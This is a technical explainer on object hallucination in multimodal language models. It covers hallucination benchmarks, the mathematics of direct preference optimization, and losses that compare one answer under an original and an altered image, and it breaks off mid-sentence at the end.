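# Training multimodal language models to use the image by comparing the same answer under original and altered images

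## Object hallucination, preference training and the benchmarks

A multimodal language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts, or describe a scene to someone who cannot see it. The descriptions often contain objects that are not in the picture. One reason is that the model relies on which things are usually mentioned together in text. For example, it may mention cutlery on a laid table that has none, because sentences about laid tables tend to mention cutlery.

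One family of training methods tries to correct that habit by keeping the prompt and the answer fixed and altering only the image, for example by cropping it or adding noise. They train the model to assign the answer a higher probability given the original image than given the altered one. These methods are variants of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses. Most of the experiments use open models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, and researchers evaluate the methods on a few hallucination benchmarks that measure rather different things.

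### From an image to a sentence

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes LLaVA, an open model that many of the experiments build on. LLaVA has a simple design with three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A projector maps each vector into the language model's word embedding space. The language model then processes the projected vectors as if they were words at the start of the prompt.

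LLaVA-1.5, the version that most later work starts from, uses CLIP ViT-L/14 as its encoder, which takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. The projector is a small two-layer network, and the language model is Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tuned Llama 2 (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024). The encoder divides each image into 576 squares (24 by 24), each 14 pixels wide, and *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports the same number of vectors per image. Training has two stages, according to the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). Developers first train the projector alone on captioned images, then fine-tune the projector and parts of the language model on instructions and responses, many of them written by GPT-4. The vision encoder stays frozen throughout.

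The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image $m$, the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y$, and in logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid m, x) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid m, x, y_{<i})$$

To get this number, one gives the model a finished sentence and any image, and the model computes the probability of the sentence given that image. The model doesn't have to generate the sentence itself, so the same answer can be compared under two images.

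### Object hallucination and the language prior

A photograph shows a dining table with a cup and a bowl of broccoli and carrots, but no fork. A model describes it as "A bowl of broccoli and a cup stand on a dining table next to a fork." The fork is an object hallucination, which Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, define as content inconsistent with the objects in the image. This definition covers only objects, so describing a green cup as red is a different kind of error.

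The model may have written "fork" because it misread something in the picture, perhaps a spoon handle, or because of its language prior, which is its expectation of what text is likely, apart from what the image shows. Suppose the model gives "fork" a probability of 0.30 at that point in the sentence, and 0.28 when a grey rectangle replaces the photograph. Then the picture contributes very little to the choice of word.

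Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, tried to tell the two causes apart with two auxiliary models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. For the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", the image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model's top guesses for the last word were fork, spoon and bowl. Across the captioning systems they tested, the ones that hallucinated more also tended to make errors that the language model would have predicted.

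Those were small captioning networks that predated large language models, but the pattern turned up again in 2023. Li and colleagues examined four multimodal language models on photographs containing a dining table. Between 56 and 66 percent of the objects the models hallucinated were among the ten that most often accompany dining tables in the COCO photo collection. Reliance on the language prior would produce this pattern, but this is a correlation, and objects common around tables may also be easy to mistake for one another. The training history makes such reliance plausible. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) note in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* that LLaVA learned from about 150,000 synthetic dialogues about images, while the text-only instruction set Flan has over 100 million examples.

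### Direct preference optimization

In preference training, each prompt $x$ has a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). In the table example, $y_w$ could be the description without the fork and $y_l$ the one with it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived the method for text alone, so this explanation starts without the image.

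**The preference probability.** Assume that every response has some hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends on the difference in reward. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent.

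**The best model for a given reward.** The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from where it began. The starting point, a frozen copy of the model, is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting, which the procedure measures as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' response probabilities. This trade-off has an exact solution:

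$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response's new probability is its probability under the reference model, scaled up or down according to the reward and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. The partition function $Z$ is a sum over all possible responses. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ responses of twenty tokens, so the sum is infeasible to compute directly.

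**The reward, written in terms of the model.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Computing it takes two passes through a network. The second term is intractable, but it depends only on the input, not on $y$.

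**The cancellation.** Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it drops out. Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi_r$, and call its implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$. Asking the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

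$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

There is no reward model left, and no reinforcement learning.

At the start of training $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Let $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose training moves the log-ratio of the description without the fork to $+2$ and that of the description with the fork to $-3$. The implicit rewards are then $0.2$ and $-0.3$, their difference is $0.5$, and the loss falls to about $0.47$. The DPO loss depends only on this difference, so log-ratios of $-5$ and $-10$ give the same loss, even though the good description has become much less probable than it was at the start.

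Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that two reward functions that differ by a function of the input alone imply the same preferences and the same best model. For example, adding five points to the reward of every possible answer to one prompt changes neither. The offset matters only when someone compares rewards across different inputs.

For a multimodal model the input consists of the image and the prompt together, so $(m, x)$ replaces $x$ throughout. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, write out the result:

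$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}_m} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m, x)}\right)$$

This is the response-comparison loss, which compares two responses to the same image and prompt. The partition function is now $Z(m, x)$, and it still cancels because both responses share the same image. It no longer cancels when the two terms contain different images.

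### Measuring hallucination in free descriptions

The most direct test is to have the model describe a picture and count what it got wrong. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the standard count, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

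$\text{CHAIR}_i$ is measured over individual objects and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ over whole captions, or whole responses in later papers. The scoring program covers COCO's 80 object categories and uses a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if it is labelled in the image or named in a human-written reference caption. Using only one of these sources counted some objects that were present as hallucinated, because human captions leave out some objects and the labels leave out others, such as coffee tables.

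Object recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions, should accompany these rates. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports it to check that a low rate doesn't come from leaving out content.

The photograph of the table contains five COCO objects: dining table, bowl, broccoli, carrot and cup. The caption mentions bowl, broccoli, cup, dining table and fork. The fork is not in the photograph, so one of the five mentions is false and $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 20 percent. That one error is enough for the caption to count fully towards $\text{CHAIR}_s$. The caption names four of the five real objects, missing the carrots, so object recall is 80 percent. The caption "A bowl of broccoli stands on a dining table" would reduce $\text{CHAIR}_i$ to zero but also reduce recall to 60 percent, so a lower hallucination rate alone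 does not show that a model sees better.

$\text{CHAIR}_i$ also counts repeated mentions of the same object. If the model adds "The fork lies beside the bowl", the caption has two false mentions out of seven, or 29 percent, although the new sentence names no new object. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) found that 57 to 65 percent of object mentions repeat a category already named in the same caption, for LLaVA-1.5-7B and four models trained from it. The paper therefore also reports a distinct-object rate, which counts each object once and stays at 20 percent in the example.

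CHAIR scores from different prompts or caption lengths are not comparable. When Li and colleagues changed the instruction from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", the original LLaVA's $\text{CHAIR}_i$ rose from 10.5 to 18.8 percent and its $\text{CHAIR}_s$ from 32.7 to 62.7 percent. The average caption also grew from 64 to 91 words.

**Object HalBench** applies CHAIR to long descriptions. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) made it more stable by using eight different prompts that ask for detail, and later papers do the same, usually on 300 instances. They report a response-level rate (the counterpart of $\text{CHAIR}_s$) and a mention-level rate (the counterpart of $\text{CHAIR}_i$). Absolute numbers still vary between papers. For the same untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B, *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports 54.7 percent at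 the response level and 15.9 percent at the mention level, while Liu and colleagues report 56.5 and 27.9. The response-level rates are close, but the mention-level rates differ so much that the scoring programs probably count mentions differently. Only comparisons within one paper are therefore safe.

**AMBER** has a description part and a question part. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, collected 1,004 images and annotated the visible objects by hand, background included, across 337 object categories. The model receives the prompt "Describe this image." A program extracts the nouns, discards those that are not on the benchmark's object list, and computes four measures for each response, which it then averages:

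| Measure | Definition | Untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | share of mentioned objects that are not in the image | 7.8 |
| Cover | share of annotated objects that the response mentions, i.e. object recall | 51.0 |
| Hal | share of responses with at least one hallucinated object | 36.4 |
| Cog | share of mentioned objects that are on a list of likely inventions for that image | 4.2 |

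A fork would fit on the Cog list for our photograph, since annotators filled these lists with absent objects that the scene suggests. The noun extraction can mistake the colour "orange" for a fruit, or wrongly count the "water" in "water bottle" as a hallucinated object.

**MMHal-Bench** consists of open questions rather than requests for a description. Sun and colleagues wrote 96 image-question pairs covering twelve object topics and eight types of question, such as counting, spatial relations and questions about an absent object. They kept questions on which a 13B LLaVA hallucinated. "What is the fork made of?" would be a suitable question for our photograph, and the right answer is that there is no fork. GPT-4 grades the answers without seeing the image, using a list of the objects in it and a human-written reference answer. Papers report an average score from zero to six and a hallucination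 rate.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust the grader. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges in 94 percent of cases on responses from two models. Yu and colleagues concluded that it could not detect hallucinations reliably because the object lists are incomplete, so they had people judge the hallucination rate. Both findings can hold, since a grader with an incomplete list is least reliable on models that mention many true details missing from the list. Short or evasive answers can also score well on the benchmark. With only 96 questions and a hallucination rate near one half, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a difference of three or four points between two models is weak evidence that one hallucinates less.

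### Yes/no questions

**POPE** (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) replaces the description with questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Li and colleagues took 500 COCO images and asked six questions about each, half with the answer "yes" and half with "no". They chose the absent objects in three ways, each giving a separate split of 3,000 questions. The random split uses any absent object, the popular split uses absent objects that are common in the whole dataset, and the adversarial split uses absent objects that often occur with those in the image. The fork belongs in the adversarial split, where the language prior most strongly favours "yes". All three splits are still used, for example in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026).

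The main POPE score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent, so its F1 is 66.7. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to 95 to 99 percent of the questions and scored between 67 and 69, little better than always answering "yes", so it barely distinguished present objects from absent ones.

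AMBER's question part is larger, with 4,924 questions about existence, 7,628 about attributes such as colour or number, and 1,664 about whether two objects touch. AMBER calculates precision and recall for "no" answers, whereas POPE calculates them for "yes" answers. The correct answer to every AMBER existence question is "no", so a model that always says "no" would get them all right, and a gain on these questions may come from a general shift towards "no". "Recall" therefore has three meanings in this literature, and only object recall, or Cover, measures how much of the picture a description mentions.

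**HallusionBench** goes beyond objects to charts, maps, optical illusions and short image sequences. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HallusionBench*, assembled 346 images, 181 of them edited by hand, and 1,129 yes/no questions. They wanted to separate "language hallucination", a conclusion drawn without the visual input, from "visual illusion", a misreading of it. The benchmark has three accuracies:

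- aAcc is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- fAcc is the share of images for which it answers every question correctly.
- qAcc is the share of questions that it answers correctly for every image they go with.

The last benchmark is the most interesting here. Editing the image usually changes the correct answer, so a model that answers from its language prior gives the same answer for both versions and gets at least one wrong. Liu and colleagues, who used DeepSeek-V3 as the grader to save money, measured an aAcc of 41.7 percent and a qAcc of only 4.0 percent for the untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B. But few of the questions concern everyday objects, so a training method could stop a model from describing forks that aren't in the image without changing either score.

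Studies disagree on how well yes/no answers reflect what models hallucinate in free descriptions. Li and colleagues found close agreement in two models. Of 1,303 objects to which InstructBLIP answered "no", none appeared in its captions, and for MiniGPT-4 the count was 5 out of 1,445. This evidence is weaker than it looks, at least for InstructBLIP, because its captions averaged about eight words in the same paper's CHAIR tests and had little room for any object. Yu and colleagues found that yes/no tests do not reflect behaviour in long responses well, and Wang and colleagues' *AMBER* results also suggest this. CogVLM and Qwen-VL each hallucinated in 23.6 percent of their descriptions, yet answered 69.0 and 81.2 percent of the yes/no questions correctly. GPT-4V had the best accuracy on the questions, at 83.4 percent, but hallucinated in more of its descriptions than either, at 30.7 percent,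 while also mentioning far more of what was in the images.

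## Preferences learned without the image

The response-comparison loss includes the image in both of its terms, but the gap between the terms doesn't have to come from the image. For example, if the preferred description is the shorter one in most training pairs, a model can lower its loss by learning to write shorter descriptions, whatever is in the photograph. Wang and colleagues, who introduced MDPO, call a preference learned without using the image an unconditional preference.

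The term "unconditional preference" describes what a training signal teaches, whereas neglect of the image is a behavior that can be measured without knowing how the model was trained. *To See or To Please* (2026), for example, computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a model's token probabilities with and without the image. A value near zero means that the image hardly affects them. Either problem can occur alone. A model that has learned to write short descriptions may still take every object in them from the image, and a model that ignores images may have had no preference training. An unconditional preference for short descriptions can even improve a hallucination score, because shorter descriptions have less room for invented objects.

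### The argument

The case against the response-comparison loss goes like this:

1. In many preference pairs, the text alone indicates which response is preferred.
2. The loss can therefore fall without any change in how the model uses the image.
3. So training need not improve grounding, meaning how closely the text follows the picture.

For a model to reduce the DPO loss without using the image, the preferred responses must share some feature, such as length, wording or typical content, that the model can make more probable in general. It isn't quite enough that the preferred response is often likelier given the text alone. DPO measures change from the reference model, so a response that was already likelier at the start doesn't reduce the loss.

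Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split the model's preference into a text part and an image part:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, x)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}}_{\Delta_{\text{text}}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}}_{\Delta_{\text{image}}}$$

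The DPO loss depends only on how much the sum has grown since the start of training. In the earlier example of the two table descriptions, the sum grew by 5 and the loss fell to 0.47. The loss would be the same whether all of that growth was in $\Delta_{\text{image}}$ or all of it was in $\Delta_{\text{text}}$. In the first case, the photograph now adds more to the model's preference for the description without the fork. In the second, that preference has grown by the same amount even when the model is given no photograph.

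The second premise therefore follows from algebra, but the first is an empirical claim about datasets and has to be checked. The conclusion is only that training *may* fail to improve grounding. How often it does fail has to be measured separately.

### How much the text gives away

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) checked the first premise with reward models, which give each response a single score. They started from InternVL2-8B, an open multimodal language model, and replaced the layer that predicts words with one that outputs the score. Their three preference datasets included VLFeedback, the source of the Silkie pairs that Wang and colleagues used. They removed the images from training, testing, or both, and counted how often the preferred response got the higher score, which would be 50 percent of the time with guessing.

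| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| no | no | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| no | yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| yes | no | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Training without any images lowered scores by 1.2 points on average. The models trained with images scored only 2.8 points lower when tested without them, so they too had mostly learned to judge the text.

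Length explains little of this. The preferred response is the longer one in 60 percent of VLFeedback pairs and 68 percent of RLHF-V pairs, but accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers balanced the lengths in the test sets. A flaw specific to POVID is that its rejected responses were made by inserting hallucinations into good answers, and the insertions often describe things the question didn't ask about. The text patterns also transferred badly between datasets. Reward models given the images averaged 91.4 percent accuracy on new pairs from their own dataset and 68.1 percent on pairs from the other two.

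These are separate reward models, not models trained with DPO. They show that the text cues exist and that a network trained on such pairs relies on them, but they don't show how much a model trained with DPO relies on them.

Other preference data leave less room for text cues. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* that the two responses in ordinary preference data often differ in wording and style rather than in anything visible. They ran ordinary DPO on about 10,000 VLFeedback pairs, and again on about 11,000 pairs of their own in which the responses disagree about a visible detail, such as which object is present or how many there are. Averaged over nine benchmark metrics, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved by 0.8 percent with VLFeedback and by 7.5 percent with the new pairs. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 57 to 65 percent with VLFeedback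 and fell to 53 percent with the new pairs. For the later LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B, the rate rose from 46 to 48 percent with VLFeedback and fell to 38 percent with the new pairs. The loss was the same throughout, so the choice of pairs seems to explain much of the difference. But the datasets also differ in other ways, since GPT-4o wrote the questions and reworded the responses in the new one.

### Training with the images removed

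Wang and colleagues used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B on 10,000 Silkie pairs, once with the images and once without them. Bunny combines a SigLIP vision encoder with the small language model Phi-2. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly better. Wang and colleagues concluded that DPO may leave the image unused, and proposed adding a loss that compares the same answer under two images.

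The result compares two very small effects. DPO with images raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of six and lowered its hallucination rate from 58 to 56 percent. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of about two points, the standard error of an average over 96 questions is about 0.2, which is larger than the whole gain. The gain also came entirely from the twelve questions about the environment, where the average rose from 2.25 to 4.25. On the other 84, it fell slightly, from about 2.10 to 2.00.

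The two runs may have matched because the model learned little in either. Unconditional preference could explain this, but so could preference labels too noisy to learn from. A shortage of data is less likely, since Wang and colleagues found that DPO did not improve steadily as they added pairs.

Equal scores also don't show that two models use images equally. *Multimodal QUD* (2026) describes models that write questions about scientific figures. A version fine-tuned only on text matched the multimodal version on one diagnostic but relied much less on the figure, as measured by how much harder the reference questions were to predict when the figure was removed. The Bunny experiment has no second measure like this.

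The closest parallel on newer models uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems, rewarding correct and properly formatted answers. They kept the diagrams in one condition and replaced each with a grey canvas in another, then tested all models with real diagrams. Accuracy was 17.5 percent before training. It rose by 23.8 points after training with diagrams and by 12.5 points after training with grey canvases, so about half of the gain required no visual information. For the 7B model, that share was 78 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 64 to 92).

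When the researchers removed the diagrams at test time, no model gained more than five points over the untrained one. The model trained on grey canvases therefore did use the diagrams it received at test time, although it had learned nothing from diagrams in training.

The effect disappeared on a task that text alone could not solve. Ye and colleagues showed the 7B model plots of labelled points and asked, for instance, for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. They moved points between plots while keeping the question fixed, so that the answer depended on the picture. After 30 steps, training on real plots beat training on grey canvases by 35 points on average over four runs, and training on grey canvases produced essentially no improvement. Training on real plots helped less when the prompt also included a caption from which the model could read off the answer. The gain, tested without the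 caption, fell from 32 to 12 points.

This supports the mechanism in a much newer model, with larger effects than in the Bunny run. But the tasks have a single correct answer and the experiments don't measure object hallucination, so they don't replicate the DPO result.

DPO can also make a newer model rely more on text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on 1,834 pairs, then tested it on images and text passages that gave conflicting evidence. The trained model followed misleading images less often overall, but in one of the two input orders it favoured the text even more than before.

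### The perplexity test

Wu and colleagues looked for neglect in a model before any preference training. They used perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid m, x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \log \pi(y \mid m, x)\right)$$

Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. They drew 1,000 examples from CounterCurate, a collection of paired images that differ in some detail, such as a dog in one and a cat in the other. For each caption, they measured perplexity with the matching image, the contradicting image, and no image. Average perplexity was lowest with no image and highest with the matching one, even though the matching image should make the caption easiest to predict.

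The images changed the model's probabilities in the wrong direction. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to disregard visual information, but a model that disregarded the images entirely would have the same perplexity under both.

Caption style may explain part of the result. Multimodal models usually learn to respond to photographs in full, conversational sentences, so a terse dataset caption may be less probable after any photograph than after no image. That would explain the low perplexity without an image, but not why the matching image gave higher perplexity than the contradicting one. Many of the altered images in such collections are synthetic, which could also affect the comparison, regardless of whether they show a dog or a cat.

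Subtracting each text's loss without an image from its loss with one can reduce the influence of style. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) applies such a score to 100 document images and 100 texts. The score identified the right text for 64 percent of the images before extra visual pretraining and 99 percent after it, compared with 1 percent by chance. So the model's probabilities already contained considerable information about the images before the extra training. Documents are probably an easy case because they are full of readable words.

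How the image is removed also matters. Wu and colleagues left it out, while *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) describes a similar measure using a blurred copy. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) uses a uniform grey image and warns that no model has seen such an input in training. High perplexity with a grey image may therefore partly reflect the unfamiliar input.

All these tests describe a model at one moment, but the argument about DPO needs a comparison before and after training. Feng and colleagues provide a rough one. On 200 samples, they compared LLaVA's internal representations of intact images with those of images with important content removed. The two sets largely overlapped both before and after DPO. This suggests that DPO did not make the model much more sensitive to missing content, although similar representations can still lead to different words.

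### Contextual preference gain

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, measure how much extra context strengthens a model's preference. The context they remove is a caption, not the image. Each of their examples has an image $m$, a prompt $x$ and an accurate caption $c$ that the model receives as additional text. The preference score is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses, and contextual preference gain (CPG) is the change in that score when the caption is present:

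$$\Delta(m, x, c) = \hat r_\theta(m, x, c, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(m, x, c, y_l)$$

$$\text{CPG} = \Delta(m, x, c) - \Delta(m, x, \varnothing)$$

If the score is 0.50 with the caption and 0.48 without it, the gain is 0.02, and the caption has added almost nothing to the preference.

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and RDPO, then computed the gain on 2,000 of the training examples. The values clustered near zero for all three methods. Across several models, those with a higher gain tended to have a lower hallucination rate on both Object HalBench and AMBER.

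The description of the trained models as "context-blind" is too strong. Implicit rewards measure change from the reference model, so before DPO a model has a gain of exactly zero, however heavily it relies on captions. A gain near zero after DPO means training added little to the caption's influence on the preference. The measurement also doesn't show whether the model uses the image, because the image is present in both scores.

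Their method, C²-DPO, makes the gain part of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(m, x, c) - \lambda_c \log \sigma(\text{CPG}) + \lambda_u\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(m, x, \varnothing)$$

The middle term falls as the gain grows. A model could also increase the gain by weakening its preference when the caption is absent, and the last term discourages that. In the main experiments, $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_u$ are 0.3 or 0.5. Training used about 8,600 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 12,000 for Qwen2-VL-2B, with these hallucination rates in percent:

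| Model | Training | Object HalBench, responses | Object HalBench, mentions | AMBER Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 52.7 | 28.0 | 35.5 |
| | DPO without captions | 27.4 | 15.9 | 25.5 |
| | DPO with captions | 5.9 | 3.3 | 14.9 |
| | C²-DPO | 4.8 | 2.7 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | none | 16.1 | 8.3 | 35.5 |
| | DPO without captions | 6.0 | 3.6 | 39.9 |
| | DPO with captions | 2.5 | 1.6 | 17.5 |
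| | C²-DPO | 1.6 | 1.0 | 16.1 |

In every column, C²-DPO improves slightly on DPO with captions. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the response-level hallucination rate falls from 2.5 to 1.6 percent. That is a relative reduction of 36 percent, but only about three fewer responses if the test used the usual 300. Ko and colleagues report a 60 percent reduction at the mention level, but their own figures of 1.6 and 1.0 give 37.5 percent. They don't report AMBER's Cover score, so it's unclear whether the models also mentioned fewer real objects.

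The table is also evidence against the correlation being causal. Adding captions to ordinary DPO cut LLaVA's response-level hallucination rate from 27.4 to 5.9 percent, but when Ko and colleagues tracked the gain during training, it stayed near or below zero for DPO with captions. Hallucination can evidently fall a long way without a higher gain. Adding the gain term to DPO without the last term of the loss didn't help either. LLaVA's rate stayed at 5.9 percent, and Qwen's rose from 2.5 to 3.5 percent.

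In another experiment on Qwen2-VL-2B, Ko and colleagues kept the caption and removed the image instead. The response-level rate on Object HalBench was again 1.6 percent, but AMBER Hal was 18.2, slightly worse than the 17.5 of DPO with captions. When they added noise to the image, AMBER Hal was 18.1. They suggest that the comparison works better when only the caption changes, because the image is the main evidence for an answer.

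## The loss that compares one answer under two images

A model can use text cues to lower the response-comparison loss because the two responses are different texts. In MDPO, Wang and colleagues added a comparison that uses the same response with the original photograph and with an altered copy. Training increases the difference between the response's probabilities under the two images.

### The loss

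Let $m_w$ be the original image and $m_l$ the altered one. The prompt $x$ and the preferred response $y_w$ stay fixed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l, x)}\right)$$

This is the image-comparison loss. Its other symbols mean the same as in DPO. Wang and colleagues call it conditional preference optimization (CoPO), and Liu and colleagues write it as $\mathcal{L}_{VCO}$.

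| | Response-comparison loss | Image-comparison loss |
|---|---|---|
| First term | $y_w$ given the original image | $y_w$ given the original image |
| Second term | $y_l$ given the original image | $y_w$ given the altered image |
| Shared by both terms | image and prompt | prompt and response |
| Training data | two responses per image | one good response and an altered image |

For the photograph of the table, $y_w$ could be "A bowl of broccoli and a cup stand on a dining table", and $m_l$ could be a crop that cuts off the bowl. The description fits the original photograph but not the crop.

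The split into a text part and an image part that Feng and colleagues use shows why text cues can't lower this loss. The log-probability of an answer is its log-probability without any image, plus whatever the image adds:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, x) = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \ell_\theta(m; y_w)$$

The first part is the same under both images, so it cancels in the subtraction:

$$G_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, x) = \ell_\theta(m_w; y_w) - \ell_\theta(m_l; y_w)$$

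Feng and colleagues call this gap the image-level margin. In terms of this margin, the loss is $-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(G_\theta - G_{\text{ref}})\big)$. If the model learns a general preference for short descriptions, and the answer becomes 100 times more probable under every image, neither the margin nor the loss changes. To lower the loss, the model has to make the answer's probability depend more on which image it receives.

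Because of $G_{\text{ref}}$, the loss measures growth in this dependence, so it starts at 0.693 both for a model that already relies heavily on images and for one that does not use them. Feng and colleagues trained a version that drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. Its image term is zero when the margin is at least 4.5 and rises linearly as the margin falls below that. At a margin of 4.5, the original image makes a typical token 90 times more probable than the altered one does, so few pairs are likely to reach it.

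The image-comparison loss doesn't include the rejected response, which limits what the model can learn from it. Feng and colleagues show that the image's contribution to the preference for $y_w$ over $y_l$ depends on two margins, one for each response. If training raises both margins by 3, the loss falls, but the photograph contributes no more than before to the choice between the descriptions with and without the fork. They argue that the good answer's margin matters more, because raising it directly favours the right output. But the fork appears only in the rejected response, so the loss doesn't train the model on it directly. The model learns that "broccoli" should depend on the picture, and has to generalize this to objects that the good answer leaves out. This is one reason to keep the response-comparison loss as well.

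### What a training step does

Rafailov and colleagues explain DPO through the gradient of its loss, and the same calculation works here. Write $g_w$ for the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, x)$, and $g_l$ for the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, x)$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(-\beta\,(G_\theta - G_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\big(g_w - g_l\big)$$

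A step against this gradient raises the answer's probability under the original image and lowers it under the altered one. The factor in front makes the step larger for pairs that the model still orders wrongly. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is 0.05 at the start of training and falls to 0.01 only when the margin has grown by 22, so the loss keeps widening the margin long after the model can tell the two images apart.

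Both gradients are sums over the same tokens. After "A bowl", the word "of" is almost certain under either image, so it contributes very little to either sum. "Broccoli" contributes more because its probability can change greatly with the image. If the model still gives "broccoli" a high probability when the bowl is missing, the word must come from the language prior, and the second term lowers that probability. The second term also lowers the probability of words that the text alone justifies, such as "table" after "dining".

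The two pushes can interfere, because they act on the same parameters. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses a single small step of ordinary DPO and finds that its effect on each response depends on how well the two gradients align. Applied to one answer under two images, the changes are, up to a common positive factor,

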